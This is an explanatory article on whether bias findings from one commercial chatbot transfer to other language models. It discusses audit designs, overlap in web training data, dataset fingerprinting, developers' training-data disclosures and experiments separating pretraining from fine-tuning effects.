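# Whether a bias found in one commercial chatbot also holds for other language models trained on similar web text

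## The claim and the assumptions behind it

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, researchers have searched chatbots' answers for bias, meaning systematic differences by group, topic or viewpoint. Many of these studies test one commercial chatbot at its default settings and draw conclusions about language models in general. The usual justification is that the models learned from similar web text, so a bias in one probably exists in the others.

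This reasoning is still current. Researchers working with the psychologist Morteza Dehghani at USC Dornsife, a college of the University of Southern California, reviewed recent studies and concluded that AI systems tend towards Western, high-income, educated, liberal and male perspectives. The college links this to what is most common in English-language text online. The researchers drew on a range of studies, whereas an auditor with results from one chatbot has much less evidence.

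### How a chatbot is made and tested

The first and largest training stage is pretraining. Developers show the model part of a passage, compare its prediction of the next word with the actual word, and adjust the model's internal numbers to make its predictions slightly more accurate. Much of the text comes from the web. For GPT-3, the forerunner of the first ChatGPT models, OpenAI used a collection of web pages called WebText and a filtered version of Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of pages, according to *Should ChatGPT be Biased?* (2023). Developers normally choose among filtered versions of Common Crawl rather than train on the raw archive, as the Mozilla Foundation (2024) notes. One such version is RefinedWeb, made for the Falcon models.

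Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does little else. Post-training, the name for all later training, turns it into an assistant. Developers usually start with instruction tuning, which trains the model on examples of requests carried out well. Then they have people or other models compare pairs of answers, and train the model towards the preferred ones. When people do the comparing, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The difference between base models and assistants affects how researchers can prompt them. *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2023) tested 56 models, many of which could be given the words "They are" and left to finish the sentence. Many chat-tuned models could not handle such a short prompt, so the study had to put other text around it.

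A bias audit sends a model controlled prompts and looks for systematic differences in its responses. In *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024) asked GPT-3.5 for 30-word texts about African, Asian, Hispanic and White American men and women. They used 13 formats, from biographies to horror stories, and collected 500 texts per prompt, 52,000 in all. They used a second program to convert each text into a list of numbers, then measured how similar the texts about each group were to one another. Texts about the three minority groups were more alike than texts about White Americans, by 0.18 to 0.33 standard deviations. Other audits change only a name and keep the rest of the request the same. In *What's in a Name?*, ChatGPT wrote recommendation letters, and those for female names contained more communal, socially oriented language.

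Lee and colleagues used an API, the programming interface that lets a researcher's software send prompts straight to a model. They kept the provider's default settings except for the number of texts per request and the system prompt (an instruction placed before the user's message), which they set to "chatbot". In the website or app that the public uses, the provider may add a long system prompt of its own and other features that an API caller never sees. Researchers often treat the API as a convenient stand-in for this chat product. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models*, for example, tested the GPT, Claude and Gemini versions behind the free chatbots of August 2025, but through APIs and with no system prompt beyond the task itself.

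### Two early studies of a single model

Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, used a method from psychology that resembles the game of telephone. They gave a story to ChatGPT, using the 9 January 2023 version of the website with default settings, and asked for a shorter summary. They then fed that summary back with the same request, and repeated the step with the new summary. Each experiment had five chains. The stories came from earlier studies in which people had done the retelling, so the researchers knew which details people tend to keep.

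ChatGPT kept the same kinds of information that people keep. It kept details that fitted gender stereotypes more often than details that did not, by about 6 percentage points. The advantage was about 12 points for negative over positive events, 32 for social over non-social information, and 52 for threats in an experiment based on a consumer report. The results of a fifth experiment, which used invented creation myths, also matched the human pattern.

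The researchers inferred from this that such content is widespread in the model's training data. They reasoned that people's biases come from attention, memory and transmission, whereas a bias in a language model "can only be a product of its training material". This inference is too hasty, because the request itself could have produced the bias. The consumer report came with a request to help a friend who wanted to buy the product. An assistant trained to be helpful would keep the warning that a running shoe can cause sprained ankles and drop the line about how the maker analyses your stride, whatever the web contained. The researchers acknowledged that they did not vary the wording of their request. They also described human-feedback training as new in ChatGPT-4, but Torrielli (2024), in *Stars, Stripes, and Silicon*, describes the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT as already having it.

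Stubbersfield and Acerbi warned that their results might not hold beyond ChatGPT-3, but judged it plausible that later generations would show the same biases because the training was similar. In September 2023, in *Human-like content biases in Large Language Models*, they told a House of Lords committee that "LLMs show biases analogous to humans". They named ChatGPT as the source of the evidence but left out the warning. A later paper on experimental method, *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, reports the result as one about large language models and, because these models are trained on internet text, treats it as evidence about human culture at large.

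The other study concerned politics. Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues (2023), in *More human than human*, put the 62 statements of the Political Compass, an online questionnaire, to what they called ChatGPT. The model had to pick one of four options from "strongly disagree" (0) to "strongly agree" (3). They collected its default output, the answers it gives with no persona or viewpoint assigned, and also the answers it gave in the role of an average Democrat or an average Republican. They repeated everything 100 times with the questions shuffled, averaged the answers to each question, and fitted a straight line:

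Default answer to question *i* = β₀ + β₁ × (role answer to question *i*) + error

After standardisation, β₁ is the correlation between the two sets of answers. It was 0.96 for the Democrat role and −0.12, indistinguishable from zero, for the Republican role. It was 0.97 for supporters of Lula in Brazil and 0.98 for supporters of Labour in Britain. Motoki and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT leans left and that the result raised concerns about "ChatGPT, and LLMs in general". They were more cautious than Acerbi and Stubbersfield about the cause, writing that it could lie in the training data or the algorithm and that they could not tell which.

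The main published criticism is a post in the newsletter AI Snake Oil, *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* The study tested text-davinci-003, an older model that did not power ChatGPT. When the newsletter's writers put the same 62 statements to ChatGPT as open questions, GPT-4 declined to give an opinion on 52 of them and GPT-3.5 on 33. When forced to pick an option, the models answered directly about 80% of the time. So the forced choice produced many of the "opinions", and few users talk to a chatbot that way. The Manhattan Institute's *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* criticizes political tests with fixed answers for the same reason.

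The layout of the prompt was a worse problem for the finding. The prompt listed all the statements together and, for each one, asked for the model's own choice, then an average Democrat's, then an average Republican's. Colin Fraser, whose posts are quoted in Birchtree's *Figuring out how to report on the fundamental chaos of LLMs*, tried this on ChatGPT itself and found that it agreed more with the Democrat "only when 'Democrat' comes before 'Republican' in the prompt". With the parties swapped, it agreed more with the Republican. Motoki and colleagues shuffled the questions, but that does not change the order of the parties. ChatGPT may well have leaned left in 2023, as AI Snake Oil allowed, but a correlation that reverses when the parties are swapped is poor evidence of it, and poorer evidence about other companies' models. The same three researchers, with Rodrigues now publishing as Rangel,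 later studied ChatGPT again in *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence* (Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel, 2025).

### Four assumptions

The argument that a bias found in one chatbot also holds for other language models depends on four assumptions: the models share training text, the bias comes from that text, post-training leaves the bias in place, and the test measures the model and not its settings.

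The assumption people state most often is that the models were trained on much of the same text, which outsiders can check only indirectly. *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025) points out that the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude do not disclose what their training data consists of, though the available evidence suggests that Common Crawl is the largest part. If two models shared little training text, the stated reason for expecting the same bias in both would no longer hold.

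Even if two models share training text, the claim also assumes that the bias comes from that text. Torrielli asserts that bias and toxicity in models like ChatGPT stem mainly from huge collections of uncurated internet data. Lee and colleagues thought so too, but called their account speculation because the training data is too large and too opaque to inspect. They also described an experiment that would settle the question, in which two otherwise equal models are trained, one on text balanced by race or gender and the other on unbalanced text. Most academics can't do such work at the scale of commercial chatbots. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) stopped at models of 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) for lack of computing power. If a bias came from the people who rated answers, for example, overlap in web text would be irrelevant, and an auditor would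 need to know whether another company's raters and guidelines were similar.

Post-training can also remove a bias that a model learned from web text. Companies post-train their models differently, so two base models might share a bias that only one of the finished assistants shows. *AI Snake Oil* argues that developers could in theory tune a chatbot to almost any behaviour, however far from the statistics of its pretraining data. *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, which tested GPT-3.5, warns that its results might hold only for that model. It suggests that if ChatGPT and less-used related models turned out to have different politics, the likely cause would be either fine-tuning or changes OpenAI made to inputs and outputs.

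The last assumption is that the original finding does not depend on how the test was set up. Every test fixes choices such as the temperature (how random the choice of words is), the system prompt, the wording and the way the prompt signals a person's group. If the result depends on those choices, there is no finding about the model to carry over to another one. Fraser's reordering is one case. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) tested this systematically, signalling race and gender through names, dialect, earlier conversation or an explicit statement. A test with a single cue reached a different conclusion from the one most cues agreed on in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. When GPT-5.2 gave legal advice on identical questions, some cues suggested that Black users got more favourable answers and others suggested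 the reverse. Formatting can matter as much as content. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) cites earlier work in which simple formatting changes moved a model's accuracy on classification tasks by up to 76 points.

If an assumption is false, the argument fails, but its conclusion may still be true. Models from different companies might share a bias because the companies post-train them for similar customers. Torrielli raises another possibility, an "avalanche effect" in which new models learn from text that older models wrote. Finding the same bias in five chatbots is useful information about those five, but it doesn't yet show that Common Crawl caused the bias.

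### What exactly transfers

"Other models share this bias" can mean at least four things: that they also have a bias, that it has the same direction, that it has the same pattern across groups or topics, or that it has the same size. People who cite a study often switch between these meanings.

In an invented example, an auditor sends two chatbots 20,000 loan applications that are identical except for the name, half with a man's name and half with a woman's. Chatbot A recommends approval for 70% of the men and 50% of the women. Chatbot B recommends it for 61% and 59%. With this many applications, both gaps are almost certainly real, so the finding that A is biased also holds for B. But A's gap is 20 percentage points and B's is 2, so anyone who used A's gap to estimate the harm done by B would overestimate it tenfold.

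Whether a bias exists is often the least informative of the four. Lee and colleagues compared nearly 13 million pairs of texts, so even a difference of 0.037 standard deviations between women and men was highly significant, though it was about a ninth the size of the gap between African and White Americans. The direction of the gender difference was also less certain than it looked. Among Asian and White Americans, it changed sign depending on which program measured the similarity, even within a single model.

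Even two models from the same company can differ in their biases. In *Identifying the sources of ideological bias in GPT models*, Walker and Timoneda (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 complete the sentence "A woman who has an abortion is" 500 times in each of three languages. Human coders marked which completions were pro-choice.

| Language | Pro-choice, GPT-3.5 | Pro-choice, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Polish | 43.4% | 56.6% |
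| English | 49% | 95.9% |
| Swedish | 53.4% | 67.0% |

The gap between Swedish and Polish barely changed, from 10.0 to 10.4 points. In a second test, on Catalan independence, the gap was also stable. Spanish completions were about 30 points more hostile to independence than Catalan ones in both models, while hostility fell by more than 20 points in each language. Walker and Timoneda attribute the stable gaps to the training text and the general shift to OpenAI's later filtering. The first explanation is persuasive, since Polish and Swedish text comes mostly from countries with very different attitudes to abortion. The second is less certain, because OpenAI has not fully disclosed GPT-4's training data, which may also have changed. Someone who had audited only GPT-3.5 would have been right about the gap between Swedish and Polish but badly wrong about English, which went from the middle of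 the three to almost uniformly pro-choice.

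## How much training text two models share

Language models draw their training text from broadly similar sources. Nearly all of them follow OpenAI's GPT-3 in combining a huge amount of Common Crawl with other sources such as digitised books, according to *Common Corpus* (2025). But two developers can start from the same Common Crawl archive and keep very different parts of it.

The proportion of shared text also depends on which model you start from. If developer A trains on 12 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), developer B trains on 30 trillion, and 6 trillion appear in both sets, then half of A's text is also in B's set, but only a fifth of B's text is in A's. Someone who has audited A and wants to draw conclusions about B needs the second figure, because four-fifths of B's training text was not used to train A.

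### From Common Crawl to a training set

Common Crawl is a small nonprofit whose web archive goes back to 2008. The archive had passed 9.5 petabytes by the time of *Common Crawl's Impact on Generative AI* (Baack, 2024), but the main crawl engineer told Baack that it is nowhere near the entire web. The organisation publishes a new crawl roughly every month, and the one from late 2020 held 2.6 billion pages. Every dataset made from Common Crawl starts with a skewed sample of people because, as *What's in the Box?* (Luccioni and Viviano, 2021) points out, the archive over-represents heavy internet users, who tend to be younger, English-speaking and from developed countries.

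Developers turn the archive into training text in up to four steps. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (Mansour and Heckel, 2024) describes these steps for seven public datasets.

1. **Text extraction.** A program pulls the readable text out of each page's code. Developers can run their own extractor or take the text that Common Crawl has already extracted.
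2. **Language and rule-based filters.** The developer keeps pages in the wanted language and applies simple rules. One common rule drops very short pages, and another drops pages with curly brackets, which usually mean computer code.
3. **Deduplication.** The developer removes identical and nearly identical pages.
4. **Filtering by a trained classifier.** A second model scores each page for quality, and the developer keeps the pages with high scores.

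Deduplication is the last processing step for C4, RefinedWeb and FineWeb. C4 is the oldest and smallest, with 360 billion tokens from text extracted in April 2019. RefinedWeb has 5 trillion tokens, of which 600 billion are public. Even if RefinedWeb contained every page of C4, those pages would make up only about 7% of the full dataset. FineWeb has 15 trillion tokens, and its makers chose their filtering rules and deduplication method by comparing test models trained on the alternatives.

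DCLM-Baseline goes through all four steps, and its makers used test models to choose each one. They extracted the text with resiliparse, which often puts blank lines between sentences. They trained their quality classifier to distinguish ordinary RefinedWeb pages from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers, and from high-scoring posts on a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. DCLM-Baseline therefore favours text that reads like a helpful Reddit post.

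Other filters also skew which text is kept. An English-only filter removes pages in other languages, and it may also drop pages that mix languages or use a dialect it handles badly. Luccioni and Viviano checked 5.8 million English pages from Common Crawl against a list of hateful terms and found at least one term in 17.8% of them. Two hate-speech detectors flagged only 4.0% and 5.2%. A developer who dropped every page with a listed word would therefore lose a lot of harmless text, probably including pages where members of a minority discuss the insults people use against them.

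Some developers keep the pages that most resemble Wikipedia. RedPajama-V2 and the Common Crawl part of Dolma, two other public sets, both support this filtering. Luccioni and Viviano tested the method by sorting their pages into three equal groups by resemblance to Wikipedia. In the most similar group, the share of pages with three or more sexual terms fell from 1.36% to 0.42%. The share with three or more hateful terms fell only from 6.38% to 6.19%, and one of the two hate-speech programs showed a slight increase. This partly supports the usual argument, because hostile text about ethnic groups can get through a filter that changes the set a lot in other ways.

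### Telling the sets apart

Mansour and Heckel measured how much these choices matter by testing whether a program could identify which set a single text came from. They took a small language model with 160 million parameters and replaced its last layer, which predicts the next token, with one that predicts the source. They trained it on 160 million tokens from each set and tested it on 8,192 new texts per set.

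With C4, RefinedWeb and FineWeb, the classifier was right 74.8% of the time, where guessing would get 33.3%. With five sets it was right 60.7% of the time, against 20% for guessing. A much larger classifier reached 82% on the original three. People found the task hard. Two machine learning researchers studied examples from C4 and FineWeb, then sorted 50 new texts from each, and averaged 63% where guessing gives 50%. Two people are a very small sample, but the classifier's score on that pair was far higher, at about 87%. It did better still on most other pairs:

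| | RefinedWeb | FineWeb | DCLM-Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 90.7% | 87.4% | 98.9% |
| RefinedWeb | | 75.5% | 99.0% |
| FineWeb | | | 99.2% |

Mansour and Heckel call the features that distinguish a dataset its fingerprint. To find out what these features are, they had GPT-4o mini rewrite texts from C4 and FineWeb, then trained the classifier again on the rewrites. Accuracy fell from 87.4% to 83.2% when the model rewrote sentence by sentence and kept the format, to 79.5% with a freer rewrite, and to 66.0% when the instructions also ruled out line breaks, lists and most other formatting. Removing the formatting from the original texts without rewording them lowered accuracy to 72.4%. A simpler classifier that used only word frequencies reached 63.5%. Formatting is evidently a large part of the fingerprint, though vocabulary and content also contribute.

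The choice of training set also affects what a model learns. The researchers trained a small model on each set and measured its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. On RefinedWeb text, the model trained on RefinedWeb scored 35.1, the one trained on FineWeb 38.9 and the one trained on C4 46.1, although all three training sets consist of filtered Common Crawl pages.

The fingerprints reappear in the text that models generate. Mansour and Heckel took three base models, each trained on a single dataset: Falcon-7B on RefinedWeb, DCLM-7B on DCLM-Baseline, and a smaller model on FineWeb-Edu, a version of FineWeb filtered for educational text. They had each model generate 8,192 texts, each from a single starting token. A classifier trained only on the original datasets matched 89.15% of the generated texts to the right one. Its accuracy on real texts from the same datasets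 was 89.76%, so training had preserved the fingerprints almost completely.

Models trained on sets that a classifier can tell apart may still learn the same stereotypes. The classifier identifies a set by its fingerprint, which can be as simple as formatting. It can recognise DCLM-Baseline by its blank lines, for example, and these are unrelated to how the pages describe women or Muslims. Mansour and Heckel used the word "bias" in an earlier version of their paper but dropped it to avoid confusion with social bias. When they had GPT-4o mini sort samples into 13 topics, C4, RefinedWeb and FineWeb had similar mixes.

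The classifier test also doesn't measure how many pages two sets share. If you split one large set in half at random, the halves have no page in common, but a classifier could only guess which half a text came from. If you run the same pages through two text extractors, a classifier may easily tell the results apart. Bias probably depends more on the kind of text than on the exact pages. Two companies could collect entirely different pages from the same sorts of English-language sites, and female nurses and male engineers would appear about as often in one training set as in the other. The argument for transfer therefore needs the two sets to link groups with traits in similar proportions, but not strictly to share pages. The fingerprint study did not measure those proportions.

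### What developers disclose

Anyone can inspect C4 or FineWeb, but what outsiders know about the training data of commercial chatbots depends on what the companies choose or are required to publish. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) distinguishes proprietary models from open-weight models such as Llama 3, whose parameters anyone can download but whose training data stays private. A few developers also release the data, including the research institute AI2, which trained its first OLMo models on Dolma, a dataset of 3 trillion tokens. Common Crawl supplied 85.3% of Dolma. Outsiders cannot calculate Common Crawl's share of the training data for GPT, Claude or Gemini.

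The EU's AI Act has helped somewhat by requiring developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content on a standard form. The requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Developers must name any public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data they used for a given type of content, such as text or images, according to the Spanish government's open data portal datos.gob.es (2025). By March 2026, no leading developer had published a summary, according to *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article in Tech Policy Press. Enforcement began in August 2026. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run by the Irish research group AIAL, now lists 80 summaries and another 46 models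 that seem to need one.

The summaries confirm that Common Crawl is still in use. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists it as a source of text, and it is the only public dataset the summary names. OpenAI used the same one-line statement for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, also names Common Crawl, and mentions specialised datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face without identifying them. Both companies also run their own web crawlers.

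Google discloses less. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), for the Gemini 3 Pro family, names no public dataset and refers only to material from educational, government, legal and research sectors. In the government's antitrust case over Google search, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that Google pretrains Gemini on its own collection of web text, the Google Common Corpus (*Memorandum Opinion*, 2025, quoted by the search consultant Marie Haynes). Haynes concludes that this collection supplies most of Gemini's training data and Common Crawl a smaller part, but the passage she quotes gives no proportions.

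An auditor needs to know how much of the training text came from Common Crawl, and from which pages. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found that most developers name Common Crawl without identifying the crawl they used, and because each crawl is different, nobody can look up the pages. None of the developers in that review listed the websites they crawl themselves, although the summary form asks for them. The size figures don't help either, because the form's top band is "more than 10 trillion tokens" and the latest publicly documented models mentioned in *Common Corpus*, including Llama 4 and DeepSeek v3, used between 14 and 36 trillion. Kieran Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* also criticizes the bands for grouping very different models together.

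The statement that GPT-6 Astra's training data "includes text from Common Crawl" would be true whether Common Crawl was a small share of the data or most of it. The model trained on more than 10 trillion tokens of text. If the only Common Crawl text OpenAI used were a set the size of C4, it would make up less than 4% of the total. If OpenAI used a set the size of FineWeb, Common Crawl could be most of the total.

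AIAL grades each summary for transparency and usefulness, using the method from *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). GPT-6 Astra gets C+ and D+, Claude Opus 5 gets C and D+, and Gemini 3 Pro gets C+ and C. The best grades go to developers with open data, such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. A California law, AB 2013, also requires high-level summaries and may lead to further disclosure. But *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that xAI, the developer of Grok, has asked a federal appeals court to block the law's enforcement against the company.

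In *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, the advocacy group Open Future suspects that developers all use much the same public text. This is likely but unconfirmed, since they all want as much good text as they can get and there is only one public web. However, the same disclosures give reasons to think that the rest of the training data differs.

### Licensed text, AI-written text and imitation

Each company has text that its competitors may lack. OpenAI lists private archives accessed through partnerships, and examples of office work that it commissioned from experienced professionals. Anthropic lists licensed data, private datasets and "acquired physical texts". Google lists data that it acquires or generates in its business. All three also train on some of their own users' conversations. None of them says how much of its training text comes from these sources. If they supplied 5% of the total,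 that would hardly affect the argument that a bias carries over between models because they share web pages, but 50% would seriously weaken the argument. Even a small amount might matter if the developer used it late in training, to shape how the assistant answers.

Training on AI-written text can make models from different companies more or less alike, depending on which models wrote it. OpenAI generated training text for GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Google used the Gemini 3 models in the same way, and Anthropic used some of its own unreleased models. A company that trains new models on the output of its old ones may pass on a bias that other companies' models never acquire. But OpenAI also used unnamed third-party models. If two companies use the same outside model to write training examples, both companies' models may pick up its biases.

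A company that collects web pages for training can unintentionally include text written by another company's AI. Anthropic's crawler collected the pages for Claude Opus 5 between March 2024 and July 2026, starting more than a year after ChatGPT's public release. Some of those pages were presumably written with a competitor's chatbot. This is one way Torrielli's "avalanche effect" could happen, and it would make a recent crawl a different kind of source from C4, whose text dates from 2019.

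Developers can also train one model directly on another's answers, a method called distillation. Mansour and Heckel found signs of this when they gave seven assistants the same prompts from OpenHermes 2.5 and trained a classifier to tell pairs of them apart. It separated every pair well except GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, where it was wrong 48.7% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A stronger classifier was still wrong 30% of the time on that pair.

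DeepSeek and GPT-4o were much easier to tell apart when the prompts came from collections other than OpenHermes, so Mansour and Heckel suggest that DeepSeek's post-training data included GPT-4o's answers to OpenHermes prompts. To test whether such training could make models harder to tell apart, they trained Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on 30,000 of these answers. The stronger classifier could tell Qwen from GPT-4o 97.4% of the time before this training and 79.8% of the time afterwards. The experiment shows that training on another model's answers can make two models more alike, but it doesn't prove that DeepSeek was trained this way.

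If an auditor finds the same bias in GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, the cause could be shared web pages or training on GPT-4o's answers. In the second case, the finding wouldn't help predict whether a third model has the bias if that model learned from the web but not from GPT-4o. Researchers can separate the two explanations by swapping post-training data between base models and checking whether the bias follows the data or the base model. A model may also copy another's tone and layout without copying its views. The classifier can't rule this out because it tests only whether the texts look alike.

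### How an auditor can check for overlap

When both training sets are public, an auditor can measure the overlap directly. The auditor strips the formatting, because two extractors can make the same page look different, and then searches one set for a random sample of pages from the other. If the bias concerns gender and jobs, a more relevant measure is how often each set uses "he" and "she" near the names of those jobs. Nearly equal counts in sets that share few pages would be better evidence that the bias holds for both models than different counts in sets that share many.

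Commercial models rarely allow this, so the auditor has to work with weaker evidence:

| Evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Both developers name Common Crawl | They share a source, but the amount of shared text is unknown |
| Both models reproduce the same rare passage word for word | That passage was probably in both training sets |
| A classifier can't tell the two models' answers apart | The models write alike, perhaps because one learned from the other |
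| Both summaries have the same size band | Almost nothing |

Researchers cited by Mansour and Heckel have extracted training text from models word for word. An auditor can build on this by giving both models the opening of an obscure web page on the audit's topic and comparing their continuations with the original. Only a match is informative, because models don't memorise most of their training text and developers may train assistants not to reproduce it.

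If the developer has released a base model, the auditor can also estimate its mix of training sources. Mansour and Heckel tested this on two models whose training mix was known. They had each model generate 2,048 random texts, then used a classifier to sort the texts by source. The estimated shares were close to the true ones for most sources, but the classifier confused C4 with other Common Crawl text, and those are the sources an auditor would most want to tell apart. The method needs a base model because it prompts the model with a single token, and an assistant tends to answer that with a greeting and an offer of help.

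These checks support only modest statements about current chatbots. For GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, an auditor can write that both developers report using Common Crawl, but that the amounts and the specific crawls are unknown. For Gemini 3 Pro, the auditor can write that Google pretrained it on web text, but Google's summary doesn't establish that any of this text came from Common Crawl.

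## Whether the bias comes from the web text or from later training

Two finished chatbots may share a bias because they were trained on similar web pages or because their developers post-trained them in similar ways. Comparing the chatbots can't show which explanation is right, because two companies' models differ in both stages of training.

To find the cause, researchers have to change one stage and keep the other the same. They have three main ways of doing this:

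| Experiment | What it isolates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Swap post-training data between two base models | Whether a bias follows the base model or the later data | Base models differ in design and size as well as text |
| Compare a base model with its tuned version | What post-training changed | Base models often fail to answer questions properly |
| Pretrain one design on different text | The effect of the text | The cost keeps the models small |

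All three need access to base models, which the companies behind GPT, Claude and Gemini don't release for their main chatbots. The evidence therefore comes from open models, most of them much smaller.

### Swapping the post-training data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, carried out the swap for 32 cognitive biases, systematic departures from rational judgement that psychologists have described in people. One is anchoring, the tendency to shift an answer towards an irrelevant number. In the neutral version of a test, the model plays a manager deciding what share of some equipment to allocate to a new purpose. The other version first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%. A model shows anchoring if it picks a higher share in this version than in the neutral one. Each bias gets a score from −1 to 1, where a positive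 score means the human-like bias, a negative score its opposite and zero no systematic effect.

Itzhak and colleagues tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. Tulu-2 consists of conversations between users and an assistant, while Flan collects more than 1,000 language tasks as single questions and answers. OLMo's developers had tuned their model on Tulu-2, and T5's developers had used Flan. The researchers repeated each combination with three random seeds, which fix the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples. To save computing power, they cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 and used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

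Each model's 32 scores form a list that the researchers call a bias vector. They grouped the vectors by base model and then by instruction dataset, and compared how well each grouping put similar models together. Their main measure was the silhouette score. For each model it is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the model's average distance to the others in its own group and b is its average distance to the other group. The average over all models is close to 1 when the groups are tight and well separated, and close to 0 when the grouping means little.

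Grouping the models by base model scored 0.104, grouping them by instruction data scored 0.028, and random groups scored 0.014. Only the grouping by base model was statistically significant. An algorithm that looked for two groups without using labels also scored 0.104. The base model therefore mattered more than the instruction data, but 0.104 is still a low score. Models built on different base models were on average only 12% further apart than models that shared one. When the researchers used the results of individual scenarios instead of one score per bias, the scores were closer, at 0.066 for base model and 0.034 for instruction data, and both groupings were significant.

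They then repeated the analysis on six models that other teams had made from Llama 2 and Mistral, each with 7 billion parameters. These teams had tuned all the weights, using either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Grouping the models by base model again did better than grouping them by tuning data, scoring 0.096 against 0.014. This is encouraging but weak support, because six models can split into two groups of three in only ten ways. Shuffled labels would match even a perfect result one time in ten, so no result could pass the usual 5% test.

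The finding may sound like support for the argument from shared web text. What it says, though, is that one pretrained model tends to keep its pattern through different kinds of tuning, which is a different claim from saying that two pretrained models have the same pattern. The results for belief bias show the difference. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by how believable it is instead of by its logic. On valid arguments, the average scores over three seeds were:

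| | Tuned on Tulu-2 | Tuned on Flan |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | −0.20 | −0.23 |
| T5-11B | 0.08 | 0.10 |

All six OLMo runs were negative and all six T5 runs were positive, whichever dataset the researchers used. T5 was trained on C4 and OLMo on Dolma, and most of the text in both comes from Common Crawl. An auditor who tested only OLMo and assumed that T5 shared its bias would have got the direction wrong.

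This is evidence against transfer between separately pretrained models, but it doesn't show how often transfer fails. Itzhak and colleagues chose OLMo and T5 because the models' tuned versions disagreed on some biases. On invalid arguments, the developers' own tuned versions agreed, with scores of 0.53 and 0.39. The two models also differ in architecture and size, which might explain the disagreement instead of their training text.

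Before tuning, the belief-bias scores on valid arguments were 0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5, neither distinguishable from zero. The swap suggests that tuning brought out a tendency whose direction depended on the base model. Someone who compared only OLMo's scores before and after tuning would have concluded instead that the instruction data created the bias.

The results of this experiment may not hold for current chatbots. The models are small and old, and the researchers didn't train them on human preferences, the stage where companies do much of their work on sensitive topics. Few of the 32 biases concern social groups. One of those few, stereotyping, scored close to zero in nearly every run, so the experiment provides little evidence about where stereotypes come from.

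### How much one training run differs from the next

The repeated runs also show how much a bias can depend on chance. Three copies of OLMo, tuned on the same Tulu-2 data with different seeds, scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 for status quo bias, the preference for leaving things as they are. Three copies of T5 tuned on Flan scored −0.04, −0.08 and 0.67 for in-group bias. The researchers estimate that sampling noise accounts only for scores within about 0.09 of zero. Accuracy on a general knowledge test hardly changed between seeds. Some biases were steadier. For example, all six OLMo runs had a framing effect between 0.32 and 0.66, meaning their choices changed with the wording of the same facts.

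Averaging over seeds helped somewhat. The averages correlated with the scores of the developers' tuned versions at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. The developers used full tuning, so their versions differ in more than the seed.

Chance matters in pretraining too. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* tested ten 410-million-parameter versions of Pythia, an open model. All ten were trained on the same text, but with different starting values and in a different order. The study used two stereotype tests, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, which pair sentences such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent". The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, so 50% means no overall preference.

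The ten models had similar overall scores on CrowS-Pairs, from 48.8% to 52.8%, but they differed far more within single categories. For stereotypes about physical appearance, scores ranged from 45.8% to 65.3%, so some models looked mildly opposed to the stereotypes and others clearly biased. That category has only 72 pairs, so the lowest and highest scores differ by just 14 pairs.

A commercial chatbot comes from one such sequence of training runs. A finding about a narrow trait, measured with a few dozen items, might not hold even for a second model that the same company trained in the same way. Broad averages are a safer basis for claims about other models.

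### The same design trained on different text

The most direct way to test whether the bias comes from web text is to change only the training text. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* did this with 25 models from DataDecide, a public collection. Each model has about a billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens. The training sets include C4, RefinedWeb, two versions of FineWeb, DCLM-Baseline and Dolma, along with filtered and mixed versions of these sets.

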